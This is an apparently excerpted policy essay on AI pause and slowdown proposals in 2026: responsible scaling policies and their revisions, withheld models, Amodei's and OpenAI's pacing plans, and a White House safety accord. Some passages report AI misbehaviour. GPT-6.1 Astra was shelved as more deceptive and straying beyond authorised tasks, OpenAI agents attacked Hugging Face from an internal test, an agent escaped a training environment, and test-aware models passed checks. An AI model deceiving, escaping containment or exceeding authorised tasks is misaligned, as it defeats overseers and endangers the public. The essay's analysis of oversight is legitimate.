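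Barnett's objection is also weak for someone mainly worried that people alive today might be killed. He agrees that this would be a disaster for them, but thinks anyone who puts the risk of extinction below about 15% has more to gain from faster AI. The break-even table does not support a fixed threshold. At a 5% risk, a one-year delay that halves the risk is worthwhile even if it loses up to 2.6% of the benefits, which is about three times the share of the world's population that dies in a year.

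## Company promises to stop, and models delayed or withheld

Gan and Bostrom calculate when a pause would be worthwhile, but do not say who would agree to one. In 2023 Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, was helping METR persuade AI companies to adopt conditional pauses. Each company would set out its own danger signs and safeguards in a document that METR and Karnofsky called a responsible scaling policy.

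### Karnofsky's argument for a conditional pause

Karnofsky wanted more than this. He thought there was more than a 10% risk of a world run by misaligned AI if developers built sufficiently advanced systems soon, and wrote that he would start a global pause at once if the decision were his. His ideal pause would be legally binding worldwide and would cover larger models, the chips for training them and research into better algorithms. It would lift once people could see how to go somewhat further at negligible risk, and resume before they went past that point. He thought this cycle of pausing and advancing might reasonably last for decades.

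He doubted that campaigners would get this and worried about what they might get instead. A law in only some countries could cause displacement, and a ban that covered only large training runs could leave an overhang. Even so, he thought a US moratorium on larger training runs would probably do good, because it would show other countries how serious the threat was. He expected a pause based on executive orders to do harm if the next president was likely to cancel them. He had little confidence in either guess.

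People could support a conditional promise without agreeing on how dangerous AI was. Those who think catastrophic AI is decades away lose nothing by agreeing to stop if it appears, and those who expect safety research to keep up don't expect ever to have to stop. Karnofsky hoped that conditional promises would attract a much larger coalition than an immediate pause could, and that governments would later turn them into law. He did not think company policies were enough alone. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through his spouse.

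The breadth of that coalition is also a weakness. People who sign a promise because they never expect to keep it may not support it when they have to keep it.

### Anthropic's first policy

Anthropic adopted its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 (Anthropic, 2023). The policy sorted models into safety levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The company placed its own models at level 2, meaning they showed early signs of dangerous abilities but were too unreliable to add much risk. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it scored 50% on tasks that tested for early signs that it could copy itself and survive without human help.

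Before training a level 3 model, Anthropic had to protect its systems well enough that criminals were unlikely to steal the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Before releasing one, it had to put the model through expert testing and find no risk of catastrophe. Anthropic said it would temporarily stop training if its ability to build stronger models got ahead of these protections.

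Under the policy, Anthropic measured the danger of its models as if no other advanced AI existed. It wrote that a competitor's dangerous model would not make a dangerous model of its own acceptable. Without this rule, each company could use the others' models to justify its own.

METR's original outline was more lenient. It suggested that a company could keep going if rivals' progress created unacceptable risk and the company had tried everything else, including pressing hard for regulation. The company would then have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. Karnofsky later pointed out that Anthropic had always kept the right to revise its commitments if other developers did not make similar ones, though he accepted that the company had led many people to think the commitments were firmer.

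### How Anthropic revised the promise

A conditional pause depends on tests, and Anthropic had trouble with its tests within a year. In October 2024 the company listed several ways it had fallen short of its own policy, according to its page of revisions (Anthropic, 2026). One round of tests was three days late, which hardly matters. More seriously, some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, so they could have underestimated what it could do. The company had also promised a safety margin, so that it would notice a dangerous ability well before a model reached it, but found that its methods could not measure such a margin with confidence. It replaced the fixed tests with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from the danger level, and tested every six months instead of every three.

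In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its level 3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against theft by sophisticated insiders, arguing that the dangers did not call for it. Later that month it began applying the level 3 protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that its newest model fell below that level. The change may have been reasonable, but it shows that a company can meet a safety standard by lowering the standard as well as by improving its protection.

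By February 2026 it was becoming hard to tell whether a model had reached the next threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. The company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automated AI research, but admitted that ruling this out took more subjective judgment than it would have liked. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy. Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause, and that an executive had told TIME it made little sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

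Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic in January 2025, led the rewrite and had argued for it for about a year. He gave several reasons for preferring the new version:

- Some of the old requirements were out of reach. The next safety level seemed to demand protection against state-backed hackers. Anthropic's leaders thought models might need it within two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to provide it in time without slowing the company drastically, perhaps for years.
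- The promise put pressure on the company's judgment. If staff declared that a model had crossed the line, they would trigger a very expensive stop, so they had a reason to find that it had not. Karnofsky thought they had still made reasonable decisions.
- There was no clear moment for an alarm. Nine months after adopting the level 3 protections, Anthropic still lacked compelling evidence that the risk behind them was high, despite running a randomised trial. A company that stopped in such a grey zone might persuade nobody else and look as if it had cried wolf.

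He also thought the old policy had done some good by giving many departments a common target and a reason to meet it, which improved Anthropic's defences against jailbreaks (tricks that make a model ignore its safety training). A promise to stop can therefore make a company safer without causing a pause, if the target is achievable.

Karnofsky makes a good case that the old promise was badly designed, but his argument also counts against conditional pauses in general. Anthropic kept the promise while it could meet the conditions, then withdrew it when its leaders expected the conditions to require a long stop. The critical essay *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* credits the company for openly withdrawing the promise rather than quietly breaking it, but concludes that Anthropic has basically given up on hard barriers to releasing models. Other critics complained that Anthropic employees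 had repeatedly told them they could treat the policy as a firm commitment.

### What the companies promise if rivals keep going

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following its industry-wide recommendations if other developers do not. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

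Anthropic still promises to delay in some situations involving "highly capable" models, roughly those that can automate AI research or greatly speed it up. The first three rows below are the company's own scenarios, and the last describes what those scenarios leave out.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no rival soon will | To delay development and release until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or no longer has a significant lead |
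| Anthropic has strong evidence that every rival with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety argument | To match those rivals' overall protection, and delay until it can |
| A rival has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| Rivals are close, and Anthropic lacks strong evidence that they are safe | No promise to delay, though it would "strongly consider" a pause |

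The last row is closest to the situation in 2026, when the leading American companies were rarely more than a few months apart and none had shown outsiders that it could contain catastrophic risk.

If every company adopted the promise in the second row, they might all be careful, because each would have to match the rest. But they might equally all carry on while waiting for evidence that the others were safe. An outside inspector could help by giving every company that evidence at the same time. Since April 2026, Anthropic has explicitly said that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, but its rivals can't rely on that because it doesn't commit Anthropic to pausing.

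In its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI promised not to continue developing any model whose risk remained "critical" after safeguards. The April 2025 revision still required a halt at the critical level until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards. However, OpenAI added that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protection. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the decision publicly and judge that relaxing the requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

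Google DeepMind promised less from the start. Under its Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024, the company might pause release or further development if a model had dangerous abilities and the available safeguards were inadequate. In February 2025, a year before Anthropic's rewrite, it added that its use of the framework's protections might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. According to Semafor, the heads of both companies have suggested that no single company can slow down without help from regulators.

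All three companies had therefore allowed themselves to continue if a rival did. OpenAI's version of this exception is the most demanding because the company must publicly acknowledge using it.

### Anthropic reaches its own threshold

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic announced in a revised prospectus for a planned share sale that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages.

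A company can meet the threshold in two ways. One is to have models able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic did not think was close. The other is to "observe or expect" progress at double the normal rate, with AI plausibly responsible for much of the increase and further acceleration likely.

Doubling the rate of progress squares the yearly improvement, because improvements multiply. In Anthropic's example, a developer normally uses 3 times as much computation each year and improves its algorithms by another factor of 3, for a combined factor of 9. Two years of such progress in one year would be a factor of 9 × 9, or 81. The company has to compare its pace with the fastest it achieved over at least three generations of models without much help from AI.

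Anthropic based its decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. A document published with its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, and dated the day before, says that this model probably had not met the threshold. That is compatible with the decision, which concerned the company's direction rather than a single model. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold in July, but adds that most of the relevant researchers on both sides leaned towards thinking it had not.

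Counting expectations makes sense because benchmarks show faster progress only after the research behind it has happened, so a company that waits for them may act too late. Anthropic admitted in its filings that it had previously failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. But outsiders cannot check a forecast without its details, and Zinner notes that the company did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when.

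The 2023 approach would have required a company that crossed such a threshold without adequate safeguards to stop, but under version 3.4, reaching the threshold does not itself require any delay. Anthropic plans to record all critical development work and use AI to search the records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or models. It also plans ambitious security research, regular alignment assessments and tougher internal tests of its safeguards. In the November filing, it wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications", and on December 2 it still listed the July text as its current policy.

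The decision makes the first two rows of the table more relevant, because Anthropic now expects to build the kind of model they cover. But a delay would also require clear evidence that its rivals were far behind, or strong evidence that they were safe.

### The models companies held back in 2026

Companies did hold models back in 2026, though they did not present these decisions as conditional pauses under their policies.

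In April, Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview because of a leap in its ability to hack. It gave the model to selected organisations to find and repair flaws in their own software. The research group Epoch AI examined the public evidence in June and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but no clear practical gain in its ability to find them. On June 9, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

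This delay was meant to let defenders use the model before most attackers had anything like it, and to give Anthropic time to prepare safeguards for a general release. It had little to do with slowing development. Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos 5 alongside Fable 5, so work on stronger models had continued in the meantime.

Berkowitz reported that OpenAI decided in August to slow development of Astra over cybersecurity concerns. This decision is harder to assess because outsiders cannot easily measure a slowdown unless the company publishes its original schedule. Even if they knew that training had slowed, they could conclude little from it if OpenAI had moved the same chips and staff to another part of the project.

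In late September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters quoted the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised. This seems to be a rare case of a test result stopping a release outright. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers waited perhaps a month or two longer than planned.

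The wait did not necessarily make the later model safer. OpenAI could have used the time to correct the training that caused the bad behaviour, or it could have just trained the model until its scores improved. Either approach would produce a model that passed, and the cases of test awareness show that a pass alone is not enough to tell which one OpenAI took.

Other companies kept releasing models during OpenAI's delay. Google released four between late September and mid-November, including Gemini 4 Neon, according to the testing company Artificial Analysis. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in early November. Anthropic released new Claude models in November. These releases show that a delay of a few weeks by one developer does not slow what the public can get from the others. The companies had probably planned them long before, so their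 timing does not prove that OpenAI's delay moved any development elsewhere.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic came closest to an actual pause. At the end of November, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had taken several steps to slow itself down. According to the main passage, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

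Amodei said Anthropic wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model's weights before it trained the next generation. He said the delay was not a response to any incident. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on stronger models to projects that included alignment. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models, while existing models remained available.

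Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart. He put their lead over Chinese models at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. A six-week delay would use up about 12% to 23% of that lead if the Chinese companies kept their pace. Anthropic could absorb one such delay, but not many, unless its rivals slowed down too.

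The six-week delay probably improves safety only modestly. At the rate of learning Gan assumes, six weeks of safety research would cut a 10% chance of catastrophe to about 9%, a reduction well worth having if his assumption is right. Moving 100 people to safety work could matter more than the delay if they stay on it after January.

Readers of StanislavKrym's post disagreed about whether the delay was real. One asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining other models and would now use its chips for later training stages, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that such a deception would be so serious that someone inside the company would probably expose it. A third pointed to the transfer of researchers as a real sacrifice.

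The sceptic's question matters even if Amodei was sincere. Reinforcement learning and work on better algorithms can continue while a company waits to start a large pretraining run. Outsiders can't tell how much Anthropic slowed down without knowing what its chips and researchers were doing in November and December.

The delay also counts against a prediction Karnofsky made in February, when he wrote that he did not believe this sort of policy would lead any frontier company to slow down significantly on its own. Nine months later Anthropic slowed down alone, although the policy did not require it. Berkowitz had remarked in September that the company had gone back and forth on the value of slowing down alone.

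Amodei still considers stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He adds that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. This resembles a conditional pause, but he names no test for whether anyone can, and the company would be judging its own work.

### What staff told Axios

Some employees think the companies have already reached a point where they should hold back. On November 24, Madison Mills of Axios reported that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. She wrote that both companies had models far stronger than their public ones, and that these had proved hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought researchers could fix the problems, while others wanted to stop training new models entirely.

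Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Anthropic also said it might slow down or hold back.

The report does not establish how dangerous the models were. "Many" employees could be a small share of either company, and worried employees have more reason to talk to a journalist. But these employees know about models and test results that the public cannot see. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) notes that Amodei confirmed part of the account six days later, when he disclosed the delays to Anthropic's releases and pretraining.

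### Why withholding a release is not a pause

Anthropic's first policy separated deployment risks, which come from people using a model, from containment risks, which come from merely having one. Withholding a model from the public removes much of the deployment risk but leaves the containment risk, because thieves may still steal the model or it may escape while staff are testing it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, came from a test inside OpenAI.

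A withheld model can also keep advancing research, including work on its own successors. VandeHei and Allen report that on the day Amodei published his essay, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind recent encryption standards. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but cryptographers were alarmed enough to form an emergency review group.

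Withholding a model slows a company somewhat. The company loses revenue that could have paid for chips, and it learns less about how the model behaves with ordinary users. Rivals can't train their own models on the withheld model's answers, which may slow them too. But the public and most outside researchers can't examine the model, and competitors can sell weaker systems to the customers the company turned away.

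If a company stops selling its best models but keeps improving them, the gap between what it has and what the public knows about will grow. Governments and safety researchers would then be preparing for models that are already out of date. A company that delays training avoids this problem because the stronger model does not yet exist.

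## The 2026 call by AI developers to slow down

A company that delays training alone may fall behind rivals that continue. During 2026, people who build frontier AI increasingly asked for a way to slow every developer at once. Their requests became more specific between June and the end of November, when the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI published proposals on the same day.

### Anthropic's June report

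In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, described how much of the company's work AI had taken over. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase. Anthropic also asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the program four times as fast. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. People were still better at choosing which problems to work on.

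Favaro and Clark thought it would probably be good to slow AI development if anyone could do so effectively. They wanted the world to have the option of a slowdown or a temporary pause, and wrote that Anthropic would expect to join one if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. They were less enthusiastic about one laboratory stopping alone, which it could do immediately but which "accomplishes much less" because it changes which company leads without starting a wider discussion.

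A worldwide pause would require several well-funded laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions and confirm that the others had stopped. They would also need to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Anthropic admits that verifying a pause would be harder than verifying compliance with many arms treaties. A training run is easier to hide than a missile silo, it uses general-purpose equipment, and a developer that cheats could take the lead.

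The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not consider Anthropic's report a genuine call to slow down and saw no chance of a slowdown. The AI researcher Gary Marcus, quoted in Outlook Business, thought Anthropic was seeking publicity for its coming share sale by getting people to discuss an option it did not plan to take. The Internet Governance Project (2026) disputed the underlying fear that self-improving software would lead to an all-powerful AI.

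Suspicion was reasonable in June, because a company gives up nothing by making a promise that depends on a verification system nobody has built. Anthropic's later decision to delay its next model is some evidence against Marcus's view, though the delay was only weeks long.

### What the employees asked for

In July, employees of several frontier companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

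The statement had 1,134 signatories on July 28, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved that day. By mid-September it had 1,386, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, commented that pacing would work only internationally and that "a bad implementation can make things worse". John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted laboratories to start designing the tools before the government got involved.

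The signatories may have had a very mild slowdown in mind. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes Dean Ball, who signed, as saying that he and most signatories he knew meant a temporary slowdown, to a rate still much faster than today's. For example, if AI research were on course to run at five times its old pace, holding it to three times would fit Ball's description. That would still be well above METR's central estimate for Anthropic in late 2026, which was 1.9 times.

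### Amodei's three steps

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12. He gave two reasons for writing it: AI was speeding up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

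1. Embedded evaluators. These are outside safety assessors with access to a company's systems like an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI* (2026) adds that they would have offices, badges and company laptops.
2. Democratic coordination. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei warns that some of this is legally difficult and would need government support.
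3. Global coordination. The United States and other democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian governments as far as they could verify compliance. In November he made clear that he meant cooperation with China on safety while keeping export controls in place.

Without evaluators, no company could be confident that its rivals were keeping an agreement to slow down, although evaluators don't slow development themselves. Anthropic committed to accepting them immediately, whatever other companies did.

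Altman replied the same day. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes him as agreeing on the need to pace development and promising that OpenAI would admit evaluators too, a promise that outsiders could later check. Musk, by contrast, said only "Dario is right", according to *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026). He had signed the 2023 letter and launched xAI within months, so his agreement alone is weak evidence of what his company would do.

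Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the general direction, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, had dissented two days before the essay appeared (Parekh, 2026, *‘All Together Now’ in AI*). Altman stressed that pacing did not mean stopping. ABC News reports that he expected progress to remain rapid but thought it should be "slower than it otherwise could be".

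### The proposals of November 30

Amodei's second essay contained five principles for US legislation. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, quotes much of the detail. The table compares the five principles with the proposal OpenAI published the same day.

| Proposal | What it could slow | How anyone would check |
|---|---|---|
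| Risk assessments | Training and internal use of each new frontier model | The company assesses itself and publishes serious incidents |
| Testing and auditing | Training, internal use or release, since the government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk | Government agencies or outside testers they license |
| Embedded evaluators | Nothing directly | Evaluators see for themselves whether safety practices work as the company describes |
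| Speed limit | AI research, because a much more capable new model could not help improve later ones for 60 to 90 days | Evaluators could see which models researchers were using |
| Pacing the frontier | Training or use of models that pass a capability threshold without better safeguards to match | Officials would have to judge both the capabilities and the safeguards |
| OpenAI's shared limits | Any step past an agreed level of ability relative to people | Developers show that their safeguards are adequate, but OpenAI does not say who would verify this |

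Amodei wants the government to follow a defined procedure when it blocks a model, so that officials cannot decide arbitrarily or in secret. He would also let states pass stricter laws in most areas and keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

Amodei still calls a general halt infeasible and undesirable because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from it, and believes that developers can build it safely. A law that stopped a company from training a model until its safeguards caught up would be a conditional pause, not the general halt he objects to. It would be stronger than the promises companies made in 2023, because the company could not rewrite it.

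In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argue for continuing to build smarter AI while limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes their two principles: the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and developers would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each threshold.

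As written, OpenAI's limits are stricter than Amodei's waiting period. They would stop development at the next threshold until the safeguards were ready, whereas a waiting period lets development continue even if safety research achieves nothing. But Altman and Brockman do not say where the first threshold should be or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

They suggest perplexity as a shared measure of progress. It measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text, so a perplexity of ten is like choosing among ten equally likely options. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, which Pachocki had proposed as a measure a week earlier, so it also misses much of what a model gains from reinforcement learning.

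The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. This is more directly related to the danger than a perplexity score, but developers could misjudge it if training has made a model's chain of thought misleading.

Altman and Brockman argue that cautious companies need shared rules to avoid falling behind. They write that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a closed-off training environment, and that the pause had "a real competitive cost".

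### How much time a waiting period buys

Anthropic also adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) reports that the company may lengthen it over time.

Researchers keep working during the wait, but they have to use an older model. If a new model would make research 20% faster, work that takes 60 days with the old model would take 50 with the new one, so a 60-day wait sets the company back ten days. If the new model would double the speed of research, the same wait sets the company back 30 days. The rule therefore slows development most when AI is improving fastest. Amodei compares it to a control rod, which limits the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

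Two groups have estimated the total effect over several generations of models:

| Wait after each new model | Delay until AI fully automates AI research (Lifland) | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay until superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

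The last column comes from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026). Like Lifland, they used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so their agreement with him is not independent confirmation. Lifland calls both of his figures for the longer wait highly uncertain. He also makes the generous assumption that this wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement.

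All these delays are far shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. In Gould and Bostock's results, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by about 2.1 days for each day of waiting. At that ratio, a year's delay would require a wait of nearly six months after each model. The wait would probably have to be even longer, because the ratio is higher for a 14-day wait (about 2.6), which suggests diminishing returns. Amodei's law would let an agency extend the wait substantially, so it could eventually delay superintelligence by a year, but the initial period he suggests would not.

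Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues. He thinks this estimate is slightly too low, but even a delay several times as long would be much shorter than six weeks.

### Is it better to slow down or to stop?

Governments that want a pause have to decide when it should begin and when it is safe to end. Supporters of a slowdown say it avoids both decisions, since it can start at once and continue for as long as AI is dangerous. Researchers would keep getting new models to study, and workers and lawmakers would have more time to adapt to each one. A slowdown would also avoid a sudden end to the limits, when developers would use everything they had saved up.

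Supporters of a pause reply that choosing the right speed is just as hard as choosing the right moment. If researchers find during a pause that they need stronger models, governments can allow development to resume slowly. They add that continued progress doesn't show that going further is safe.

If AI is 24 months from a dangerous level and governments want to double that time, they could stop development for 24 months and then let it resume at the old pace, or they could halve the pace for 48 months. After two years, models would still be at today's level with the pause, but a year more advanced with the slowdown. However, the last year of progress before the dangerous level would take only 12 months with the pause, compared with 24 months with the slowdown.

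The pause is therefore better if today's models are already dangerous, or if researchers can still learn most of what they need from them. The slowdown is better if the most valuable research requires models just short of the dangerous level. Amodei describes current models as an almost endless source of insight, which supports a pause more than he acknowledges.

A halt is also simpler to enforce in one respect, because any large training run violates it. Under a slowdown, companies keep training models, so inspectors have to judge whether they are going too fast. Inspectors can't ignore small experiments under either policy, though.

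### The case that pacing is too little

Lifland supports Amodei's first three principles and likes the waiting period, but he thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. He wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing. He also prefers a cap on the computing power each company uses for AI research to a rule that blocks models with inadequate safeguards.

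Häggström compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In September he understood Amodei to be proposing a speed of about 50 km/h, though Häggström thought the driver needed to stop. After seeing the 14-day wait, he changed the figure to 85 km/h in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). Even if there were six more generations of Claude between the start of rapid self-improvement and the most dangerous models, six such waits would total only 84 days, and research would continue throughout.

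Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to Anthropic's strategy as well as the length of the delay. Under this strategy, which Amodei calls a "race to the top", Anthropic builds leading models carefully, and its rivals copy its safety practices to attract staff and customers. Mowshowitz accepts that this happens. But a company at the front also pushes its rivals to build superintelligence sooner, and he considers even Anthropic's standard of safety "woefully inadequate". If he is right about that standard, raising the whole industry to it is not worth speeding the industry up. Amodei concedes that a company can influence others without being in the lead, though less strongly.

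Mowshowitz also complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that careful work can make the risk very small. He agrees with Amodei about state laws and liability. They disagree mainly about how difficult alignment is. A strict version of Amodei's plan might be enough if a year or two of extra research would solve most of the problem, but if it needs ten years, even a well-enforced 90-day wait is far too short.

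### Would the rules protect the largest companies?

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to benefit itself. VandeHei and Allen quote his argument that audits and similar requirements are fixed costs, which large laboratories can absorb. For example, a $20 million compliance bill is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion a year, but 100% for one that earns $20 million. Sacks thinks the plan fails completely for the many small custom models that businesses use.

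Amodei had answered a similar charge in August, when he told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic tried to slow frontier companies while giving smaller competitors an advantage. Many of the rules it had supported exempted companies with low revenue or low training spending, or applied only to the most capable models. A well-drafted exemption would answer most of Sacks's complaint, because a business that adapts an existing model is not training a frontier one. But AI safety advocates also worry about small models, especially those that people can download and alter, and an exemption would leave these outside the rules.

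The proposals could also harm open-weight models. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, no evaluator can watch everyone who runs it, and no waiting period can stop them from using it for AI research. A government would therefore have to enforce the rules before publication. If it blocked a model, researchers and small companies that can't afford to train their own couldn't use it, even for harmless purposes. The rules would hardly affect open models that stay well behind the frontier. But if lawmakers fixed the threshold at today's frontier, open models would reach it as they improved, even if closed models were far ahead by then.

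### Self-interest and weak enforcement

The technology critic Dave Karpf thinks Amodei is sincere but that the public shouldn't rely on his sincerity. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that all of Amodei's September proposals benefit Anthropic, which wants the government to require tests and audits that Anthropic already carries out. He expects the company to revise the proposals if they get in its way, and points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public.

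Karpf objects more specifically to the embedded evaluators. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks admit those supervisors because the law requires it and regulators can impose heavy fines. Karpf also asks who would pay AI evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Evaluators paid a fifth of that would eventually apply to work there, and evaluators paid the same salary would probably depend on money from people who had invested in the company. He expects the evaluators to resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed.

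Amodei partly addresses this in his November essay. He now wants the law to require evaluators, and argues that only a legal mandate can make every company comply. But a mandate alone would not determine who pays the evaluators or stop them from taking jobs at the companies they assess.

METR's record at Anthropic gives Karpf's argument mixed support. METR has repeatedly criticised the company's evidence, which a captured evaluator would be unlikely to do, but Anthropic had the final say over what METR could publish. A law could reduce this problem by letting evaluators report everything to a regulator, even if the public saw less.

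Anthropic's voluntary steps have done it little harm so far. Its 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the minimum wait Amodei proposes that the law require. Parekh's *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (2026) notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement. Share prices move for many reasons, but investors do not seem to have expected the wait to harm the company seriously.

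By early December, Congress had not enacted any of Amodei's principles, and the companies had signed only a voluntary accord at the White House. Karpf quotes the writer SE Gyges, who argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. A law requiring embedded evaluators would give them authority that the company could not revoke.

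## How governments responded

The company heads who asked for shared rules in September 2026 needed governments to write and enforce them. The Trump administration's main response was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the president and six technology executives signed on September 29.

### What the accord commits companies to

The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg of Meta, Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Huang of Nvidia. "Super Intelligence" here is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) describes an order he signed the same day to replace the older term.

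Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes much of the text. Each company that trains or deploys frontier models should have four layers of checks:

1. Internal controls. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, especially where they could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. It also has to make sure that they don't break into other systems.
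2. An internal team, which confirms that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator, which assesses the controls independently.
4. An independent committee of the board, which receives reports from everyone above.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The accord leaves open the possibility of making these steps law.

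The safety agreement between the White House and major AI developers has no deadline, no penalty for companies that ignore it and nobody assigned to enforce it. It also doesn't limit the pace of development. Trump called it "morally binding", as Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

The auditor also has a narrow task, which is to assess whether a company's controls operate "as intended". The company decides what the controls are intended to do, so an auditor could truthfully confirm that weak controls work as designed. The four layers don't require a company to stop training while it fixes a problem, or to publish what the auditor finds. Karpf's worry about evaluators who depend on the companies they assess also applies here, since each company chooses its own auditor.

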